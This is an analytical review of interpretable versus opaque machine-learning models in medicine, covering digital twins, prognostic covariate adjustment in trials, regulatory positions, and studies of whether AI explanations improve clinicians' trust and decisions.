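Readable parts can help a developer find faults, but a model without them isn't necessarily unfit for use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case that such a model is unfit, at least when the stakes are high and a readable model would do as well. Its examples are mostly risk scores for courts and hospitals, so the argument needs some changes before it applies to a model that simulates patients.

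### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. By an explanation she means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation that always matched the black box would be just as good a model, and a readable one, so nobody would need the black box.
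2. If people still need the black box, its explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases.
3. Nobody knows which cases those are, so neither the explanation nor the black box deserves trust when mistakes are costly.
4. A readable model is its own explanation, which can't differ from what the model computes.
5. With structured data and meaningful inputs, a readable model is often about as accurate as a black box.
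6. For high-stakes decisions, then, people should use the readable model wherever it is as accurate.

If an explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group her patient is in. Even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough, because a second model can produce the same outputs in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

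Step 2 relies on Rudin's definition of an explanation. It is true of anything that is meant to copy the whole model. It doesn't apply to a curve that a developer draws by rerunning the model with different baseline scores, because nobody could use the curve in place of the model. Rudin would, reasonably, call the curve a summary or a trend rather than an explanation. But a summary can be incomplete without being false, and whether the missing part matters depends on what someone wants to know.

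A surrogate model built to explain a generative model can miss a great deal, because it would have to match a whole distribution. "90% agreement" has no obvious meaning when the output is a thousand simulated futures.

### Is a readable generator as accurate?

Rudin supports step 5 mainly with evidence from classifiers. She writes that when the data are carefully prepared, logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks or random forests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she reports, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large improvements came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it. Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though she allows that one might exist.

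Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, apply the argument to medicine, concentrating on survival and risk prediction. One of their example models predicts tumour volume from groups of related genes and was at least as accurate as a random forest while using far fewer inputs. They discuss generative models as a way to share data between institutions.

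A generator has to model many more quantities than a risk score does. The most transparent version of Unlearn's Alzheimer's model I can think of would use one linear equation for each of its 54 outcomes at each of eight visits. With 76 inputs, that makes 432 equations with 32,832 coefficients, which cover only the means. Limiting each equation to five inputs would cut this to 2,160 coefficients, but there are also 93,096 correlations between pairs of the 432 quantities. Rudin cites an old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. A developer could read any one of these equations, which is more than a transformer allows, but nobody could take in the whole model.

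Few studies directly compare readable and opaque generators on patient data. In INTERVenE, the model built on named clinical states, using those states barely hurt risk prediction, but the generative version ranked patients less well than a rival network. Step 5 therefore remains largely untested for generation. The lesson of the grid project probably carries over better, since patient records are also messy and a developer who can read part of a model is more likely to notice problems in the data.

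### The argument from scale

Developers of large event models have a different reason to prefer opaque designs. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained three transformers, called Comet, on the records of 118 million patients. The models range from 62 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers used simulated futures from each model to make predictions for 78 tasks, and compared the results with those of regressions, boosted decision trees and transformers they had trained separately for each task.

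The largest Comet model matched or beat the best specialised model on most tasks. For hospital readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. It did worse on every diagnosis task for patients starting or changing treatment for high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why. For first diagnoses of six diseases, it had the higher AUROC for only one, but it scored higher for all six on a measure better suited to rare events.

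Waxler and colleagues also measured how the best model size *N* and the best amount of training data *D* depend on the computing budget *C*:

$$N \propto C^{0.520}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.512}.$$

A tenfold increase in budget calls for a model and a dataset each a little over three times as large. Forecasts improved on nearly every task as the training loss fell, and most had not levelled off.

These results show that a large transformer forecasts better than a small one, but both are opaque. None of the specialised models was a readable generator, so the study doesn't measure how a readable one would compare. Matching the large transformer would now be harder, though, because a readable model would have to be built for 118 million patients. Transformers also have a practical advantage, because they can take in a new kind of event without anyone deciding what it means, whereas experts had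 to define all 506 of INTERVenE's concepts. Rudin herself concedes that readable models take more work and expertise.

Scale is less of an advantage where data are scarce. A bigger computing budget wouldn't give Unlearn more patients with ALS to learn from. Even Comet's largest version went through its training records about a dozen times.

Waxler and colleagues claim a "unique form of interpretability" for such models because a clinician can read the individual simulated futures. Reading them is useful for spotting implausible sequences, but it doesn't show how the model produced them, so Comet isn't intrinsically interpretable in the sense used here.

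### Treatments that nobody fully understands

Doctors prescribe acetaminophen, metformin and many antidepressants without a full account of how they work. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be held to the same standard, because medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy and rigorous tests of whether something works are often more reliable than theories about why. He thinks developers should test a model as they would test a drug, preferably in a randomised trial that measures patients' health, and that a model that passes is good enough even if it is opaque. London adds that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths.

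London's warning conflicts with Rudin's conclusion less than it seems to. Rudin prefers the interpretable model when it is as accurate as the alternative, and London is warning about models that are less accurate. If both knew how accurate two models would be in use, they might well choose the same one. They disagree about how well a good test result predicts accuracy on future patients.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a related position, basing trust in a model on validation, robustness checks, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds these conditions sensible but too vague to apply. Under Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, a reliable model need only be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a bad model would qualify.

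Grote objects to London's argument because results for drugs and models don't generalize in the same way. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a well-designed trial will carry over to ordinary patients, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because that hospital labels its data differently or uses different equipment. One network that had outperformed eye specialists in development couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand where the lighting was poor.

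Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reply that this is a problem with the model and its training data, and that explaining each output wouldn't solve it. A doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. They reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus or trend towards one. In their view, many supporters of explainability argue against a machine that decides alone, when the proposal is usually for a tool that a doctor uses along with other evidence.

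I think the reply is right about explanations of single outputs. It is less convincing about models with readable parts, because inspecting those parts can reveal a fault before a patient triggers it.

### Faults outside the test population

Suppose a model's forecasts are badly wrong for a type of patient that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. A test on 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no such patients. A test on 5,000 would include about five, but if each of their forecasts were 20 points too high, the average error would change by only 0.02 points. If the test patients came from trials that excluded people with kidney failure, adding more patients from those trials would not show how the model performs in kidney failure.

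The asthma rule from the pneumonia project is a harder case because it was accurate under existing care. More testing under the same care would have confirmed the rule, but anyone who read it could see the danger.

Rudin gives the example of a network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. She says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this, which concedes a lot to post-hoc methods. Her claim may be too optimistic, because these methods did poorly in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with shortcuts that nobody suspected.

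Grote thinks opacity matters only when it gets in the way of a purpose, and he names two: judging whether a model will work elsewhere, and helping clinicians make good decisions with a model. Transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for the first. A model trained on more varied data may work elsewhere even if nobody understands it, and nobody can tell by inspecting a model that a hospital's patients have changed.

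He also distinguishes two kinds of interpretability by design. *Strong* interpretability means using simple models such as regressions and decision trees, while *moderate* interpretability combines deep learning with some readable parts, as the neural Boltzmann machine does. Grote thinks strongly interpretable models are unlikely to match the best networks on difficult clinical tasks, and he is more hopeful about moderate ones. His main example is a network for mammograms that compares each lesion with typical ones. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that nobody had compared it with an unrestricted network. He prefers interpretability by design overall, partly because he expects such models to be more stable across hospitals, but he acknowledges that this still needs evidence.

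### When randomisation corrects the forecast

In a randomised trial, the design can do much of the work that people expect of interpretability. The main example is *prognostic covariate adjustment*, or PROCOVA, which Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, set out while working at Unlearn. First, a team trains a model on earlier patients to predict how someone would do without the new treatment. The team then fixes the model and applies it to the baseline data of every participant in the new trial, treated or not. The result for each person is the prognostic score, which for a digital twin is simply its mean. Finally, the team estimates the treatment effect by a regression that includes the score. In its simplest form, this is

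$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \tau W_i + \beta M_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where *Y* is the outcome, *M* is the score, and *W* is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls. The estimated effect is then

$$\hat\tau = (\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0) - \hat\beta\,(\bar M_1 - \bar M_0).$$

The first bracket is the ordinary comparison between the two groups, and the second is the difference between their average forecasts. Randomisation makes that difference zero on average, because assignment doesn't depend on anything in a patient's record.

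Suppose the treated patients average 23.0 on the ADAS-Cog at the end of an Alzheimer's trial and the controls average 25.5. The raw difference is −2.5, which favours the drug. But the twins' averages were 24.5 for the treated group and 25.5 for the controls, so the treated group happened to include people with a better outlook. If the regression gives *β* = 0.8, the adjusted effect is −2.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = −1.7.

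If every forecast were 10 points too high, both averages would rise by 10 and the estimate would still be −1.7. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, the regression would give a *β* near zero and the estimate would return to about −2.5. Neither number is the true effect, but over many repetitions of the trial both methods would be right on average, and a good score makes the estimate vary less. Because *β* is estimated from this trial's patients, their data determine how much weight the forecasts get. *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026) restates the general result that in large trials the estimate converges to the true average effect, even if both the score and the regression have the wrong form.

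The gain in precision depends on the correlation *ρ* between score and outcome. If the two groups are the same size and have the same variance and correlation, the trial needs 1 − *ρ*² times as many patients as an unadjusted one. Schuler and colleagues tried the method on an earlier trial of the fatty acid DHA in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease. Their prognostic model was a random forest of 1,000 trees, trained on 6,919 other patients. Adjusting for its score narrowed the confidence interval for DHA's effect on the ADAS-Cog, but DHA still showed no significant benefit.

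In the historical data, the forest's correlation with the outcome was 0.44, which would save 19% of the patients. But the best single baseline measurement, a comprehension score, had a correlation of 0.39, which would save 15%. So a thousand trees saved only four percentage points more than one number that any clinician can read. (PROCOVA uses nothing but the mean, so a twin's spread and correlations don't help here.)

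A poor model makes a trial more likely to miss a useful drug's effect if the sponsor relied on the model when planning the trial. For example, a trial might need 1,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but the sponsor expects a correlation of 0.5 and enrols only 750. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3, the trial needed 910 patients, and the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 72%, although the estimate is still unbiased.

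This protection requires that the score use only baseline data and that the team fix the model without looking at the trial's results. The guarantees are for large samples, so they offer limited assurance in a trial with a dozen patients. Schuler and colleagues also show that if the groups are unequal and the treatment works better for some patients than others, adding the score can reduce precision unless the regression includes terms for the interaction between score and treatment.

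The method also needs a continuous outcome. For survival times, the obvious equivalent is to add the score to a Cox model, which estimates how much a treatment multiplies the rate of death. According to *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026), this loses the "risk-free" property because a hazard ratio can change when an analyst adjusts for another variable, even in a perfectly randomised trial. The adjusted and unadjusted analyses therefore estimate different quantities. The paper proposes a way to avoid this problem.

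### Twins without a control group

If twins *replace* the control group, their errors directly affect the estimated treatment effect, which is now the treated patients' average outcome minus their average forecast. Suppose the drug does nothing, the patients average 25, and the twins average 28. The drug appears to have prevented three points of decline. Enrolling more patients makes this false benefit look more certain. With a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 0.8 for 100 patients and 0.4 for 400, so the same three points go from about four standard errors to more than seven.

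Bertolini and colleagues found smaller errors of this kind when they reanalysed two trials. With randomised controls, a constant error in the forecasts would have cancelled out. Mixing earlier patients into a small control group is an intermediate case. Schuler and colleagues say such methods usually make a trial more likely to detect an effect, but can't strictly control the rate of false positives.

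A readable model would help a little here. Someone reading it might notice, for example, that its forecasts depend on which study a patient joined. But if care has improved since the historical patients enrolled, the model contains no information about that change, which concurrent controls would reveal.

A twin that helps to choose *one patient's treatment* must estimate what each treatment would cause, which forecasting accuracy doesn't test. Feng and colleagues set out what such a model needs if its data come from ordinary care. The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so an unrecorded impression of frailty that doctors act on breaks this requirement. Patients like this one must also have had some chance of receiving each treatment. If a hospital always starts dialysis once creatinine passes 3.0, its records contain no untreated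 patients above that level, and a simulated future without dialysis is guesswork for them, however realistic it looks.

Making a model readable fixes neither problem. The asthma rule was readable but still useless as a guide to treatment. But a clinician who can see which inputs a model uses can at least tell what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A doctor who knew that a model had no input for frailty could allow for it herself, whereas with an opaque model she might count it twice or not at all. Of the uses discussed here, I find Rudin's case strongest for this one, provided that clinicians actually use what they can see.

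### What regulators have asked for

In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines accepted the method for the main analysis of randomised trials with continuous outcomes. None of the conditions in the opinion's concluding statement requires the prognostic model to be interpretable. The committee treats the method as a special case of ordinary covariate adjustment, so false-positive control doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

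Its requirements concern data and planning:

- Sponsors should estimate the correlation between score and outcome on data that the model hasn't seen, and allow for it to be lower in the new trial.
- They have to establish that the historical patients are relevant to the new ones, which may fail if standard treatment has changed.
- A smaller trial must still be large enough for its other purposes.
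- Sponsors should not use the main regression to estimate effects in subgroups.

The committee declined to approve any general procedure for building the model, so each sponsor has to justify its own. Its opinion also excludes regressions with interactions between treatment and covariates. Schuler and colleagues recommend these interactions when the groups differ in size, so a sponsor who randomises two patients to the drug for each control can't have both the approved analysis and the full guarantee of better precision.

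The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar position on the statistics. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* reports that the agency's 2023 guidance endorses adjusting for baseline covariates to gain precision without increasing false positives. The FDA's approach to models that clinicians use directly is close to what London wants. Grote reports that by 2022 the agency classed these models as medical devices, with the same evaluation process as other devices in a similar category, such as ultrasound.

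Unlearn has an obvious interest in how these rules develop. In its *Comment on “Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Request for Information”* (2024), the company told the US government that a digital twin's risk depends on its use, and that the "paramount criterion" should be performance in that use. It lists masking and SHAP among its practices for making models trustworthy, alongside version control and a description of the architecture, but doesn't propose that regulators require masking or SHAP.

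European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". This right probably doesn't cover a forecast that a doctor weighs against other evidence, unless she simply follows it. Rudin objects that where people have a right to an explanation, the law doesn't clearly require the explanation to be accurate.

Rudin goes further and proposes two alternative rules for certain high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The European Medicines Agency already asks for something similar, in that a sponsor who wants to use PROCOVA should justify its advantage over ordinary adjustment for a baseline measurement.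 For the DHA trial, that advantage would have been the four percentage points.

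## Do explanations improve clinicians' trust and decisions?

The case for interpretable clinical models assumes that clinicians make good use of what these models show them. Clinicians usually say they trust a model more when it gives explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations from AI that reads medical images. Thirty-three of the studies measured trust directly, usually with a questionnaire, and 24 of those found an increase. Decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

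A clinician can trust a model more and still make worse decisions with it, so trust and performance need separate measures.

### Trust, agreement, accuracy and reliance

*Stated trust* is how much clinicians say they trust the model, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. *Agreement* is the share of final decisions that match the model's advice, and *accuracy* is the share that are right. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires separate rates for correct and incorrect advice.

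Suppose clinicians answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. The model is right about 80 patients and wrong about 20. In this invented example, an explanation has the following effect:

| | Followed correct advice (80 cases) | Followed incorrect advice (20 cases) | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 68 | 8 | 76% | 80% |
| Advice with explanation | 70 | 14 | 84% | 76% |

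The explanation leads clinicians to follow two more pieces of correct advice and six more of incorrect advice, so their agreement with the advice rises by eight points and their accuracy falls by four. A researcher who measured only trust and agreement would probably call it a success.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that the model is right, *a* the rate at which clinicians follow correct advice, and *b* the rate at which they follow incorrect advice. Then

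$$\text{agreement} = qa + (1-q)\,b, \qquad \text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-b).$$

An explanation improves accuracy only if *q*Δ*a* is larger than (1 − *q*)Δ*b*. Each extra point of *a* makes up for as many as four extra points of *b* when the model is right 80% of the time, and as many as nineteen when it is right 95% of the time. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore show that explanations improve accuracy even though they make clinicians much worse at catching errors. The harm would appear if the model moved to a hospital where it was wrong more often.

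When the advice is a number, such as a drug dose, researchers can measure how far it moves the clinician:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{initial dose}}.$$

A doctor who planned to give 10 units, saw a recommendation of 20 and settled on 15 moved halfway toward the recommendation, which is a weight of 0.5. This measure works well for prescribing in intensive care, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Whether a weight of 0.5 is good or bad depends on the quality of the recommendation, so the measure needs separate values for good and bad advice.

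### Why the reviews give different pictures

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and left out any with fewer than 30 decision-makers. Their results are less favourable to explanations. Thirteen studies measured how explanations changed performance: five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse. Ten studies measured trust or similar attitudes, which rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in three. (The abstract says simply that explainable AI increased clinicians' trust, which is more than these counts support.)

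Some of the drops in trust were desirable. In two studies, clinicians trusted the model less when it gave an explanation for incorrect advice. In three others, however, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

Jackson and colleagues list at least six of the studies under both trust and performance. The two outcomes matched in only two of these six, with both rising in one study and neither changing in the other. Explanations raised trust but lowered performance in a third study, and lowered trust but raised performance in a fourth. Of the remaining two, one found an improvement only in trust and the other only in performance. Six studies are too few to estimate a correlation, but they don't support using trust as a substitute for performance. Only 5 of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, and only two measured agreement with incorrect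 advice as a sign of overreliance.

The imaging review may look more positive partly because many of its studies were small. About two thirds had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

A bigger problem is that some of these studies compared clinicians who had explained AI with clinicians who had no AI, so the measured benefit of the explanation includes the benefit of the prediction. For example, one study that Ud Din and colleagues count as showing improvement had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlighted regions. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points gained. The remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant, and some of it could come from seeing the scans again, since the neurosurgeons went through the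 three conditions in that order. Of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the explanations, 31% were for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

The other low-risk studies in the review give little reason to expect large benefits. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the AI's explanations became more detailed. They also found its output harder to understand, though their trust stayed about the same. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of explanation and often understood them less well than they thought, which is a problem for every study that relies on self-reports.

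Opinion surveys provide even weaker evidence. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, another systematic review, reports increased trust in four of seven imaging studies. One of the seven surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This is a correlation between two opinions, and physicians who like AI may rate it highly on both.

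### Does the type of explanation matter?

Ud Din and colleagues think explanations improve clinicians' trust and decisions, and argue that examples and named concepts help more than heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Examples include *counterfactuals*, altered versions of an image that would have received a different diagnosis. These make a doctor compare alternatives instead of accepting the explanation at a glance, as they can with a heatmap.

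There is limited evidence that explanations improve clinicians' trust and decisions, though the idea is plausible. In the largest supporting experiment, 118 non-experts were randomly assigned to counterfactuals or one of two kinds of highlighting. Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but none of these outcomes is a clinical decision. The two studies that reported better protection against errors had 10 and 16 participants. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Either approach could work by slowing the doctor down, in which case a prompt to reconsider might work as well without any explanation.

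Three studies of prostate cancer detection on MRI allow a rough comparison of heatmap-style and concept-based explanations. In one, ten radiologists gave heatmap-style methods low ratings for trust and usefulness, mainly because the methods highlighted the wrong places. A companion study found no improvement in detecting lesions. In the third, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with interactive, concept-based explanations. The studies also differed in design, so it is unclear whether the design or the type of explanation accounts for the different results.

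Jackson and colleagues found that local explanations, which concern one patient, improved performance more than global ones. But two studies that compared local methods with one another found no difference in performance.

### What happens when the model is biased

The largest experiment with faulty AI advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. After two cases without AI, participants saw six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of these cases, and a systematically biased model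 made them for the other three. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

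With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit but couldn't rule out a useful one, which is a more exact reading than Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. Reliably detecting a real difference of 2.3 points with the same design would take more than 4,000 clinicians.

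Even if the explanations had helped by that much, they would have recovered only a fifth of the loss. For predictions alone, the gain and the loss cancel out when the model is biased in about 20% of cases, since 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) is 0.20. Above that rate, clinicians would do better without the model. With explanations, the break-even point is about 33%. These estimates are rough, but a bias that applied to every patient over 80 or every patient at one hospital could easily affect a third of some clinician's caseload.

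Ud Din and colleagues mention another experiment, which they excluded because it used hand-designed explanations. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numbers reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. Since people made these explanations, a poor attribution algorithm can't account for the result, and a more faithful one might not have helped.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

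In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. One group used AI with explanations and the other used AI without them. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on images with lesions and accuracy on images without lesions, was 83.8% for the group with explanations and 79.1% for the other group, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

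Both groups had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%. If that rate is the share of images with a lesion that radiologists correctly flagged, the whole improvement came from images without a lesion. Radiologists would have correctly cleared about 77% of those images, up from 68%, which would mean the explanations prevented false alarms but did not help them find more disease.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, radiologists who saw explanations overruled the AI's incorrect outputs less often. If it is the same experiment, explanations improved accuracy but worsened one half of appropriate reliance, which the formula above allows.

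Skin cancer studies also found benefits. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised trust and confidence among 116 clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, compared a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms with a standard one. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Eye tracking showed that they looked longer when they disagreed with the AI, which is when an explanation can help most.

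*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a much larger effect, but its main comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI itself. Participants detected 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule and 60% to 62% with AI and supporting information. One group saw the model's general performance, another saw how much each symptom contributed to the prediction, and a third saw similar cases. All three groups detected about the same share of infections, so explaining the individual prediction added little or nothing beyond reporting the model's general performance.

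### Intensive care and the emergency department

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors for simulated patients, which made it safe to test dangerous advice. They prescribed first on their own and then again after seeing an AI's recommendation, changing at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Some physicians failed to stop unsafe recommendations. The distance between a physician's initial dose and the group's average did not significantly predict who would accept unsafe advice.

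The physicians' initial doses varied widely even though they all had the same information, so it is hard to say what a "correct" prescription is. It is easier to define reliance in terms of advice that experts consider plainly unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a study that takes this approach. Physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, examined a mannequin and gave their prescription to an experimenter who played the nurse. In a pilot test, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' labels of advice as safe or unsafe.

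According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This seems to be the experiment's main result, and it matters because an explanation can reveal an error only to someone who looks at it.

Real clinical work adds time pressure and habit. In one study in the imaging review, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received an accurate model's COVID-19 predictions and heatmaps while treating patients. Another study, conducted during clinical use, found that diagnosis improved across three centres. Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical conditions, so it is unclear which result is typical.

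### When two methods explain the same alert differently

SHAP and other explanation methods can attribute the same prediction to different inputs, often because they measure different things. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how they would deal with such disagreements. They saw alerts for two patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate within eight hours. Each alert came with two explanations from different methods, each listing three main factors.

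For one of the two patients, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the other method's three factors did not include it. For the second patient, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

The disagreements didn't bother participants much as long as the alert was correct. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and find out for herself what was wrong. Three participants pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same clinical decision. When participants chose between explanations, they tended to prefer the one that matched their own reasoning. A senior doctor, for example, favoured the method that "fits with my ground truth".

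This is a sensible way to use an alert whose only purpose is to bring somebody to the bedside, but a poor way to choose a faithful explanation, because it selects for plausibility. Rahman and colleagues' standard has a similar weakness. They treat an explanation as more correct if it identifies the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but the model made its forecast up to eight hours earlier. If the model predicted a fall in blood pressure from a rising heart rate, an explanation that identified the heart rate would be faithful but would fail their test.

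Both alerts were correct, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would respond to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. The conflict might warn them that something is wrong, but it might also make the alarm easier to believe, since one of the two explanations is likely to sound right.

Other interviews also found that clinicians prefer explanations that resemble their own thinking. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three types of explanation for one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. They found short if-then rules too superficial. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to change, although a change that lowers the model's risk score need not help the patient. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists most trusted the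 explanation that followed clinical reasoning most closely. Their confidence fell when a more abstract format exposed errors in how the AI reached its overall decision. A company that chose explanations by popularity would therefore drop a format that had helped reveal a fault.

Stated trust also depends on factors unrelated to the model, such as how ill the patient is. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta. Three quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44% said they would for a critically ill one. Nearly four in five said that understanding an AI's output increases their trust, and the same proportion said that relying too much on AI endangers patients.

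### Readable models against post-hoc explanations

Few of these studies compare a model that is readable by design with post-hoc explanations, but Haas and colleagues describe one that does. Ten clinicians reviewed ten real patients, each with a prediction of whether the patient would be hospitalized for COVID-19. The explanations came from SHAP, from AraucanaXAI, which presents its reasons as a decision tree, and from a Bayesian network, whose diagram of linked variables is itself the model. The clinicians rated how far they agreed with each prediction and how understandable and useful each explanation was. They liked SHAP best, apparently because it was simple.

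The imaging review seems to include the same study. Clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, but they followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time whichever explanation they saw, so their preference reveals little about how explanations affected their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues say in one place that this rate held even when the predictions were deliberately wrong. If so, none of the formats did much to help clinicians notice mistakes, and the readable model had no visible advantage.

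The study doesn't support the idea that clinicians will catch more errors simply because they can see a model's structure. But it doesn't refute the case for readable models either. A study of ten clinicians could easily miss a moderate difference, and these clinicians had only a short time with an unfamiliar diagram. Readable models may also be most useful earlier, when developers are looking for faults.

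### How far the results carry over to digital twins

Nearly all of this evidence concerns systems that name a diagnosis, estimate one risk or recommend a dose. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 36 of the 45 studies were about diagnosis, and 29 used images or video. A digital twin instead gives a clinician a range of possible futures for a patient, so some of the findings apply to it better than others.

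The findings about people probably carry over to generative models, because nothing about these models should make self-reported trust a better guide to behaviour, or make doctors pay more attention to an explanation when the advice is bad. The effect sizes will probably differ, because a generative model's explanations can be harder to check. A radiologist can compare a heatmap with the image and see that it highlights the wrong lung, but someone who reads that baseline severity contributed three points to a forecast of 25 has nothing comparable to check it against.

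The clinician will also take longer to learn from experience whether her trust in the forecast is justified. Eleven of Rahman and colleagues' 14 participants said their trust would depend on repeated use and on seeing how patients fared. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, heard similar views from 16 people who care for patients with HIV. A clinician can check an eight-hour alert within a shift but must wait a year to check a 12-month forecast for Alzheimer's disease. Even then, a score of 31 doesn't show that a twin's forecast with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 6 was wrong, because about one in six patients with that forecast should score at least that high.

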